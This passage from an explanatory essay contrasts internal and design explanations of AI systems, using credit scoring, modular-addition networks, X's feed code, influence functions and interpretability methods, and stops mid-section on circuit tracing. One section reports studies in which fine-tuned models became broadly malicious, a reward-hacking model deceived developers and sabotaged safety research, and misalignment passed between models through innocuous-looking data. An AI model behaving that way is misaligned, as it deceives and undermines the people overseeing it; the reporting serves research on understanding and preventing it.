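# Explaining how an AI system works inside and explaining how and why it was designed and deployed

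## What are the two kinds of explanation?

An explanation of an AI system can describe how the system computes its outputs from its inputs, or why people built it as they did and put it to use. Philosophers, computer scientists and regulators have all made some version of this distinction, often with the software that lenders, courts and landlords use for scoring in mind, but they have not all defined the two kinds in the same way.

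A person whose loan application was refused because of a computed score might ask four questions: what in my file counted, how did the model combine it, why did the bank build a model that counts such things, and who decided to use it on me? Anyone able to read the model can answer the first two, but answering the last two requires talking to the bank's staff or reading the documents they left behind.

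### Model, training and system

A model is a mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs, and its parameters (or weights) are the numbers inside it that determine which output follows from which input. Suppose the bank uses a logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of model, with just two facts about each applicant. The model first computes a score:

s = 1.0 + 0.3 × (years of credit history) − 0.8 × (payments missed in the last two years)

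It then converts the score into an estimated probability of repayment, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The parameters are 1.0, 0.3 and −0.8. An applicant with one year of history and two missed payments gets s = 1.0 + 0.3 − 1.6 = −0.3, so p is about 0.43. If the bank lends only when p is above 0.7, it refuses the loan. With no missed payments, the same applicant would have had s = 1.3 and p of about 0.79, and the bank would have approved the loan.

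Training produced the 0.3 and the −0.8. A learning procedure went through the records of past borrowers and adjusted the parameters until the model's estimates matched, as closely as possible, who had repaid. The procedure and the resulting model are separate things, though people often call both "the algorithm". *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) reserves the word for the trained object that makes predictions on new data, though it also refers to the algorithms that do the training. Someone can know the procedure well without understanding the model. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses logistic regression in two examples, a landlord's screening of tenants and a doctor's decision whether to prescribe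 antibiotics. The procedure is the same in both, but the parameters would be unrelated.

Deployment means putting a trained model to work on real cases. The applicant then faces a system made up of the model, the software around it, the staff who operate it and the rules for its use. The cut-off of 0.7 is part of that system, but someone at the bank chose it and it did not come from training. If the bank had lowered it to 0.4, the applicant would have got the loan without any change to the model's parameters. A large language model produces text and can have hundreds of billions of parameters. The system around it includes filters and a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message.

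### Internal explanation, design explanation and testing

An *internal explanation* is an account of the computation by which a model turns inputs into outputs. The arithmetic above completely explains one applicant's score, and the formula does so for every applicant. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation of a particular decision local and an explanation of how the whole algorithm works global. An internal explanation is *faithful* if it describes the computation that produced the output. This is easy to achieve with two variables. For larger models, developers often use a *post hoc explanation*, a simplified account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, for instance by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. Such an account can be useful to the person who receives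 it even if it is wrong about the model.

A *design explanation* is an account of what a system is for, what choices people made in building and deploying it, who made them and why. Loi and colleagues, who use the term in a similar sense, give the example of a chair whose designer wanted it to be stable and comfortable. Those goals explain the number of legs and the shape of the seat. In the bank's case, a design explanation would cover why the model counts missed payments and leaves out income, why the cut-off is 0.7, and who approved these choices. The evidence is in specifications, minutes, test reports and people's memories, and may be spread across organisations. If the bank bought its model from a vendor, the vendor knows why missed payments were included, while only the bank knows why it uses the model for small personal loans. Loi and colleagues hold that the people who design an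 algorithm and those who answer for its use should have the same goals, and they regard a mismatch as a problem for accountability.

Much of what outsiders know about such systems comes from *behavioural testing*, which means learning about a system from its inputs, outputs and effects rather than from its parameters or paperwork. A tester could send the bank a thousand invented applications that differ only in the number of missed payments and would soon find that missed payments affect the outcome. In a famous real case, the news organisation ProPublica reviewed COMPAS, a risk score that American officials use in bail decisions. According to *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018), ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

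That finding was about outputs and left open why the disparity existed. Kroll explains the disparity by a design requirement that the score correspond to risk equally for all individuals. Given the arrest rates by race in that jurisdiction, the disparity followed mathematically from that requirement. Besides revealing such patterns, testing can count against an internal or design explanation that somebody has already offered, but Kroll cautions that it cannot guarantee that the tester will work out the mechanism.

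### Explaining is not yet justifying

Full answers to all four questions would still not settle whether the refusal was acceptable. A *justification* gives reasons why a decision or rule is acceptable, and these can differ from what caused it. For example, the bank might count missed payments because a data broker included that data for free, which would be a true design explanation but not a justification.

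An accurate explanation of how a system works inside can also leave open whether its design is justified. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to use the quality of a borrower's clothes, which may well correlate with income. "Your clothes lowered your score" would be an accurate explanation, but Kroll thinks the lender should reject the model because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Loi and colleagues give a case where an explanation could make a justifiable design look discriminatory. The designers of a loan model may have included race to make its predictions fairer between groups, but a post hoc explanation might show only that the decision would have gone the other way had the applicant been of a different race. The applicant cannot tell from this why the designers included race.

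### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

People who complain that they cannot understand a model may mean that it is secret or that it is inscrutable. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate these complaints. They call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". On their account, understanding a model requires at least being able to work out in one's head what it would do with a given input. They name four mathematical properties that make this easier: as an input increases, the output changes at a constant rate (linearity), moves in only one direction (monotonicity), and makes no sudden jumps (continuity), and there are few variables to track (low dimensionality). The bank's score s has all four. If it had five thousand variables whose effects reversed, jumped and depended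 on one another, nobody could work it out in their head, even if the bank published the parameters. A two-variable formula that the bank kept to itself would be secret without being inscrutable.

A *nonintuitive* model has rules that a person can read, but the relationships behind those rules make no intuitive sense. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Suppose training had also attached a parameter to the hour at which applicants submit the form. The bank's formula would be hardly any longer, and someone who applied at three in the morning would know exactly what had counted but not understand why it mattered. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because the relationship need not contradict what anyone expected; people may have no intuition about it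 at all. They also don't think that insisting on causes instead of correlations would solve the problem, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

The remedy for inscrutability is a sensible description of the rules, which is an internal explanation. To address nonintuitiveness, Selbst and Barocas look to how the model was developed for an account of why the rules are what they are.

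### Where the distinction comes from

A related distinction appeared earlier in the philosophy of mind. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways someone playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. The player could take the physical stance and trace the electrical effects of each input through the machine, which Dennett thought possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could take the *design stance* and learn how the computer is designed, including its program, assume that every part works as designed, and follow the instructions through to the move. Or the player could take the intentional stance, treat the machine as a rational opponent, and work out the best move available to it. Dennett judged the best chess computers of 1971 too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance.

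Dennett's design stance is a poor match for design explanation. Working out a program's move by following its instructions is closer to an internal explanation. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, trace the difficulty to an ambiguity in Dennett's writing. In some passages, the stance requires only that parts have functions, and the maker's intentions don't matter, as when someone buys an old iron to use as a doorstop. In others, it involves reconstructing the original engineers' reasons. Vermaas and colleagues propose two separate stances: a teleological design stance, which assumes only functions and purposes, and an intentional designer stance, which also assumes a rational designer with goals and beliefs. Design explanation corresponds to the second, because it needs a designer. Loi and colleagues, who take their idea of design explanation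 from Dennett, also read his stance this way, as explaining a system by its purpose and intentional design.

Kroll draws a different distinction, between "intensional" and "extensional" understanding. ("Intensional", with an s, is a term from logic and has nothing to do with intentions.) An intensional definition of a collection gives the rule for belonging to it, such as "the positive even numbers below ten", and an extensional definition lists its members, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Understanding a system extensionally means examining its inputs, outputs and outcomes, which amounts to behavioural testing. Understanding it intensionally means knowing its goals, requirements and mechanisms. Kroll's intensional category therefore includes much of both internal and design explanation, which suits an argument that no system is wholly inscrutable.

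The division that organisations in Britain are most likely to encounter comes from *Explaining decisions made with AI*, 2020 guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance is advice on good practice, not a statutory code, and the ICO placed it under review after a new data law came into force in June 2025. One part, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes *process-based* explanations, which demonstrate good governance in a system's design and use, from *outcome-based* explanations, which clarify the result of a specific decision. The distinction applies across six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

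Process-based explanations fall mostly within design explanation, but an organisation offers them to show that it acted responsibly, whereas a candid design explanation might reveal that it did not. The ICO describes the primary aim of explaining an AI decision as "justifying a particular result", so it does not separate explanation from justification. Outcome-based explanations are more mixed. For the rationale type, they include how the model's variables and rules transform inputs into outputs, which is internal explanation. For the data type, they cover which data went into the decision and where they came from, which the bank could find in a log. For the responsibility type, they cover whom to ask for a human review, though the ICO concedes that responsibility explanations are strictly speaking "entirely process-based". If a member of staff used the score to make the final decision, an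 outcome-based explanation also has to cover how and why that person reached it, which cannot be found in any model.

Each outcome-based item concerns a single decision, and may or may not describe the model's computation. The bank's published formula is an internal explanation, but it concerns no particular decision. The applicant's question about what in the file counted spans the ICO's categories, because the bank could answer with a list of everything it fed into the model or a list of the items that moved the score. In a model with fifty variables, most of them with parameters near zero, those lists would be very different, and only the second would describe the computation.

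Ostmann and Dorobantu offer a closer match in the Turing Institute's *AI in Financial Services*. They separate system transparency (access to information about a system's logic) from process transparency (information about its design, development and deployment). But the match is inexact. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a course page that restates their scheme, puts source code and an applicant's input data under process. According to the same page, fully understanding a loan decision requires both kinds of information.

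### The same words for different things

The literature uses "explanation" in narrower and conflicting senses. For Broniatowski, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an *interpretation* relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. For a rejected rental applicant, the explanation consists of coefficients and a threshold, and the interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should acquire one. Broniatowski's "explanation" is internal explanation. "Interpretation", like design explanation, refers to purpose, but it tells people what an output means for them and need not include who chose what, or why. NIST kept a similar vocabulary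 in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, where transparency concerns "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why".

Other writers use the terms differently. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms, but note that some practitioners use "interpretability" for a global account given to an expert and "explainability" for a single decision explained to an end user. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, recommend interpretable AI in some settings and dismiss explainable AI as "fool's gold". Their position is easier to understand given the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's definitions, which Broniatowski quotes. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained enough to be useful to someone or to respect what is known about the field, and explainable if it is a black box that a second,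 post hoc model accounts for. By her definition, a bank could truthfully advertise a model as "explainable" even if nobody at the bank could understand the model itself.

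## Why does knowing how a model was trained not tell us how it works?

A developer can understand every line of a training program, and why it is there, without knowing what computation the finished model performs, because training sets the model's parameters automatically. Beaudouin and colleagues say that neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, learn their own internal rules from data, and that people find their parameters virtually incomprehensible. They give the example of a network trained to tell dogs from wolves, which may call a dog a wolf because there is snow in the picture. A description of the training would not mention snow unless the developers had already noticed the problem.

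### What people write and what optimisation finds

A training program fixes an architecture (the arithmetic operations and their order, with the parameters left open), a loss (a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data) and a learning rule for adjusting the parameters. The usual learning rule is some version of gradient descent, which repeats one step:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

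θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, and ∇L for its gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple η of the gradient moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a large language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next in the training text. The program starts from random parameters and repeats this step many thousands of times. Nobody decides that a particular parameter should be −0.37. The only requirement is that the resulting computation lower the loss, so it may be one that no person would have thought of.

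This hardly matters for the bank's credit score. If the bank added a third variable, such as the number of loans an applicant already has, the formula would have four parameters, and anyone could still understand it because its parameters belong to named variables. The largest language models have a trillion parameters or more, and almost none of them correspond to anything with a name. Reading a trillion parameters at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

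Learned models are hard to understand partly because of their size, but also because no one can be asked why a parameter has the value it does. Beaudouin and colleagues recall that the "expert systems" of the 1970s also became too complex for users to follow, even though people wrote all the rules by hand. But somebody had written each of those rules for a reason and could in principle be asked about it.

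In one sense, the training procedure completely explains the parameters. Repeating the training with the same program, data and random starting numbers, on hardware that rounds its arithmetic in the same way, would produce the same model. But whoever reran the training would still not know how the parameters produce the model's behavior.

### A network that learned to add

The best-studied example of a computation nobody designed comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture that language models use, to add numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, counting starts again from 0 when the total reaches 113, as on a clock face, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network's dimensions imply roughly 227,000 parameters.

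The researchers gave the network 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with the right answers, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right while failing on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the parameters and internal activity what the network was doing:

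1. It places each input on a circle. For a whole number k, it represents the input a by cos(w·a) and sin(w·a), where w = 2πk/113, and does the same for b.
2. It combines the two by the identities taught in school trigonometry, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine. This adds the angles, and a total above 113 wraps round by itself.
3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.
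4. It adds up these values for five different k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

It needs several values of k because one alone separates the candidate answers poorly. For 100 + 50, with k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 and the right answer, 37, scores 1. When all five values of k are added with equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

Three results support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms reproduces 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from those scores, the loss rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts their description omitted were mostly noise.

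The training program penalised wrong answers and, through a common technique called weight decay, large parameters. It contained no circles, angles or cosines, and the network developed the trigonometry during optimisation. Someone who watched only the usual training records would also have misjudged when the trigonometry appeared. Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, the loss on both the training and the test pairs stayed flat while the trigonometric mechanism gradually replaced the memorised answers. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed the remaining memorisation.

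### Does the same training always give the same algorithm?

A few months later, it seemed that small design changes could produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and named the procedure above the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying quantities derived from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained one network with ordinary attention and another with the attention weights fixed at a constant.

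The second network still put the numbers on circles, but it seemed to use a different method, called the Pizza. It averages the two numbers' points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the disc that the average falls in. This needs only absolute values, not multiplication. The method works badly for two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average lands close to the centre, where the slices meet. The network made up for this by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. For each circle separately, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

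Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two set-ups. They reported a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. All the networks in that comparison got every validation problem right, so no one could have told from accuracy which algorithm a network used. They also found networks that did not use circles. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy met their criterion for circular representations, and the team left the rest largely unanalysed.

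Later work has removed much of this contrast. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both procedures are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one work out a number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the sets well. In the example above, frequency 14 could barely separate 37 from 45, but frequencies 35 and 52 ruled out 45.

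Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and found that those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention. They also downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a supposed Clock and a supposed Pizza, and found the same disc-shaped representation in both. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their evidence covers far more networks than the early studies did, but only one task. Their theorem depends on symmetry conditions that they checked by experiment.

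Specialists who had every parameter of a toy network, and knew everything about how it was trained, disagreed for more than two years about how it adds two numbers. They disagreed partly about what counts as the same algorithm, and examining the parameters cannot settle that question.

Other results suggest that the design constrains the mechanism more than the Clock and the Pizza first implied. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, to add numbers shown as pictures, and found the same trigonometric identities in it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier researchers had found no tidy pattern because they used the mathematical transform that suits addition. The transform that suits multiplication shows that the network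 converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to derive the mechanism from the training procedure. It studies two-layer networks, mostly adding modulo 23, and explains mathematically why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. A neuron's random starting parameters contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output grows exponentially faster than the rest, until it dominates.

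For modular addition, the task and the architecture seem to determine the general kind of algorithm, and the random starting numbers determine which frequencies a given network uses. But nobody had derived the algorithm before Nanda and colleagues found it by taking a trained network apart. The derivation by He and colleagues came three years later, for a simpler network and with a simplified activation function in the theory. No comparable derivation exists for a model trained on most of the public internet.

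### What X's published code reveals

The same gap appears in X, formerly Twitter, a social network that hundreds of millions of people use. X has published code several times for the system that picks posts for its "For You" feed. Most companies disclose less, but what outsiders can learn from the code has changed as learned parameters have replaced written rules.

Twitter's first release of its algorithm, in March 2023, contained much that people had written by hand. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, in the newsletter helloai, describes a sprawling set of services with hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are quantities that programmers chose to compute about posts and users. According to Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, earlier versions directly revealed preferences for posts by Elon Musk, the owner, and measurements that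 favoured Republican over Democratic posts. Even then, a neural network did the main ranking, and Twitter said it was withholding the trained parameters and the training data.

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of a new algorithm within seven days, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported, and the release followed that month. Its documentation, xAI's *x algorithm*, explains that engineers had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer called Phoenix, based on the company's language model Grok, now reads a user's history of likes, replies and shares, and predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate post in various ways. The system then computes a score for each post as a weighted sum of those probabilities:

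score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(copy the link) + …

Wiedemann calls this version less transparent than it might first seem, because a transformer controls the selection. Programmers who favour one author by hand must write a line of code to do it, but a trained model's preference for that author may be spread over millions of parameters, in which case reading the code will not reveal it.

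X published much more of its code on 13 August 2026. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, put the new code at ten to fifteen times the size of the old. The new code includes the filters that hide posts. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reported that it also includes the actual weights in the formula, in which copying a post's link counts forty times as much as liking it. In remarks that appear in Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch that people were getting the central ranking code. He said the aim was to let outsiders audit and criticise it.

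A made-up example shows how far such an audit can go. Suppose that for one user the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, and gives post B 2% and 0.5%. If a like counts as 1, a copied link counts as 40, and everything else is ignored, A scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 and B scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, so B goes higher in the feed. Given the probabilities, the published formula completely explains the ranking, but it does not explain why the model gave B five times A's chance of a copied link, which is the part that will interest most users. Publishing the trained parameters as well would usefully let outsiders run the model and test it on invented users, but they would still have to work out what the parameters do.

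The code is an incomplete design explanation too. It contains the number 40 but not the reason for choosing 40 over 10.

### Can the training data close the gap?

The program is uninformative because the parameters come from the data, so another approach is to examine the data. Outsiders can seldom do this, since most developers publish a summary at best, but developers can. *Training-data attribution* methods estimate which training examples caused a given output. The most direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes. Nobody can do this for a large model, because there are billions of examples and each training run costs many millions of dollars.

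Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, revived a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s. An influence function estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, without retraining:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, z is a training example and z_test is the output to be explained. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which shows which way that example pulls the parameters. ∇L(z_test) does the same for the test case. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the distance the parameters would move, given the pull of all the others. If the result, I, is negative, extra weight on z would have lowered the loss on the test case, so z helped to produce that output. Removing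 z from a set of n examples should change the test loss by about −I/n.

For the bank's original formula, with three parameters, H has nine entries and the calculation is easy. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) still estimated influence in models of up to that size, by replacing H with a much simpler approximation and searching only part of the training data. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so few outputs came from a handful of memorised texts. The most influential passages tended to share words with the output in small models, and were more often related to it in theme in larger ones. But a passage's estimated influence dropped almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order, which is evidence against the idea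 that the model had simply absorbed the passage's meaning.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such estimates. The mathematics assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and that no other minimum is nearby. This holds for logistic regression, where Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched actual retraining, but not for deep networks, where *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found that the estimates were often wrong. In response, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argued that the estimates for deep networks roughly measure the effect of adjusting the finished model to do worse on an example while keeping its other predictions much the same, rather than the effect of retraining without that example. Developers should therefore be cautious about using them to judge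 what would have happened without a certain document.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, avoids these problems by performing an easier task. It searches trillions of words of training data for exact matches to long, distinctive stretches of the text a model has just written, and displays the matching documents within seconds. This requires an index of the entire training set, which only a developer with access to the data can build. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) warn against reading the matches as causes of the output. A model may have learned a sentence from a paraphrase, which the search will miss, or assembled it from general knowledge of the language.

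The two approaches can give different answers even for simple facts. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) looked for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model could recall. Their influence-based method was better than an ordinary text search at finding passages that changed the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. Someone who asks where the model got a fact may want either kind of passage.

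Better attribution methods would reduce these errors, but they still would not explain how a model works inside. In the modular-addition experiments, the researchers had all of the training data, and every example was a correct sum. A perfect attribution method could have ranked those sums by their influence on the model's answer to 100 + 50, but the ranking would not have shown that the model used cosines to compute it.

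### Data with effects that nobody would predict

Two sets of experiments from 2025 show that people can also read a model's training data and still not know what the model will do. Both involve fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model by training it further, usually on a small dataset.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They had removed examples with telltale words such as "backdoor". The resulting model wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. This effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*, appeared in about one in five answers to a set of selected questions, and in none of the original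 GPT-4o's answers. On a broader set of questions fixed beforehand, the rate was about 6%. Before publication, other researchers who were shown a list of possible results rated the real ones as highly surprising.

In one control experiment, the assistant gave the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned, which is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing the content of the data is enough. A plausible reading is that fine-tuning changed what sort of assistant the model imitates, and that giving a teacher flawed code on request does not suggest a malicious assistant. But this interpretation came after the result, and no one would have reached it by inspecting the code samples alone.

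Follow-up work made the effect seem less specific to one dataset. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. The effect appeared at rates of up to 40%, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Anthropic on real programming tasks where it could cheat the automatic grading. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive its developers and sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. These results give developers some ability to anticipate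 the effect, now that they know to look for it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified part of the mechanism by looking inside the models, using methods like those described in the next section.

The insecure code was visibly flawed, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can also pick up traits from data that looks harmless. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher became misaligned too, even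 though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

When Cloud and colleagues had the data inspected, neither people nor language models could reliably detect the trait in it. The transfer also generally failed when teacher and student had started from different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any sufficiently clever reader could decode. The mathematical explanation Cloud and colleagues offer is that, if the two models start from the same parameters, a small enough step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher overall, whatever those outputs are about. The same numbers can therefore make one model favour owls and leave another unchanged.

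*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the subliminal learning effect to a small number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes) at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of the training largely stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts often did too. But finding the tokens required comparing teachers, which an auditor with only the dataset could not do.

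### Is the training procedure the better explanation anyway?

One response is that people are asking for the wrong kind of understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a program of fewer than a hundred lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of parameters, which hold what it has learned about how thousands of things look. They think such a network is far easier to understand through its objective, architecture and learning rule than through its trained parameters. Their main interest is the brain, and they conjecture that neuroscientists, too, would get further by studying how brains develop and learn than by cataloguing what individual neurons respond to.

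This position treats understanding as a kind of compression, in which understanding something means having a description of it short enough for a person to grasp. The training program is a short and true description. But the appearance of the world's objects may not have a short description, in which case a faithful account of the parameters would be about as long as the parameters themselves.

Modular addition is a partial counterexample, because Nanda and colleagues reduced about 227,000 parameters to five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry. But a short description was to be expected for addition, and Lillicrap and Kording could reasonably answer that recognising a dog doesn't have one. Work by He and colleagues also partly supports them, since it explains the mechanism through the learning rule.

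Lillicrap and Kording's proposal explains only what networks have in common. Betley and colleagues trained two models on insecure code with the same objective, architecture and learning rule, but only one became malicious. Adding the training data to the list helps, but the owl experiments show that the data's effect may depend on the starting parameters, which are as hard to interpret as the finished ones. The proposal is a good way to explain why networks can learn to recognise animals at all, but finding out whether a particular network relies on snow to recognise them requires testing it or looking inside.

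## How much can developers say about what happens inside a large model?

Developers of large language models can often show that a model represents a particular concept, and sometimes that the concept helped produce an output. They cannot yet fully explain why a model gave one answer rather than another. The evidence for both statements comes from *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. The modular-addition work is an example, but in that case the researchers knew exactly what task the network was performing. With a language model, they have to start by finding parts that people can interpret.

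### Neurons and features

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token of the text, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately and consist of neurons. Each neuron uses a set of weights to compute a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has about 459,000 neurons.

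One way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages or pictures that activate it most and see what they have in common. Early results were discouraging because some neurons, which researchers call *polysemantic*, responded to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts.

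A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. In simplified form, it takes a list x of numbers from inside the model and computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b) and x̂ = W₂f

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term pushes the reconstruction x̂ to resemble x. The second penalises activity, so that most entries of f are zero for any given token. The list f is usually much longer than x, and researchers call its entries *features*. Many features correspond to things a person can name, from a particular word to a sentiment. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

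### Linking features into a circuit

A list of active features does not reveal how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out a way to connect them, which they and others at Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, which uses features to predict what the MLP layers will add to the residual stream. For Haiku, the largest had 30 million features.
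2. Substitute these features for the model's neurons. The result is a *replacement model*.
3. Run the original model on one prompt. Record where its attention layers looked and hold that fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's numbers, add an error term to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret the error terms.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output.
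5. Discard the minor contributions, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen one group, and check whether the later features and the output change as expected.

The fourth step is simple arithmetic because attention is fixed. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

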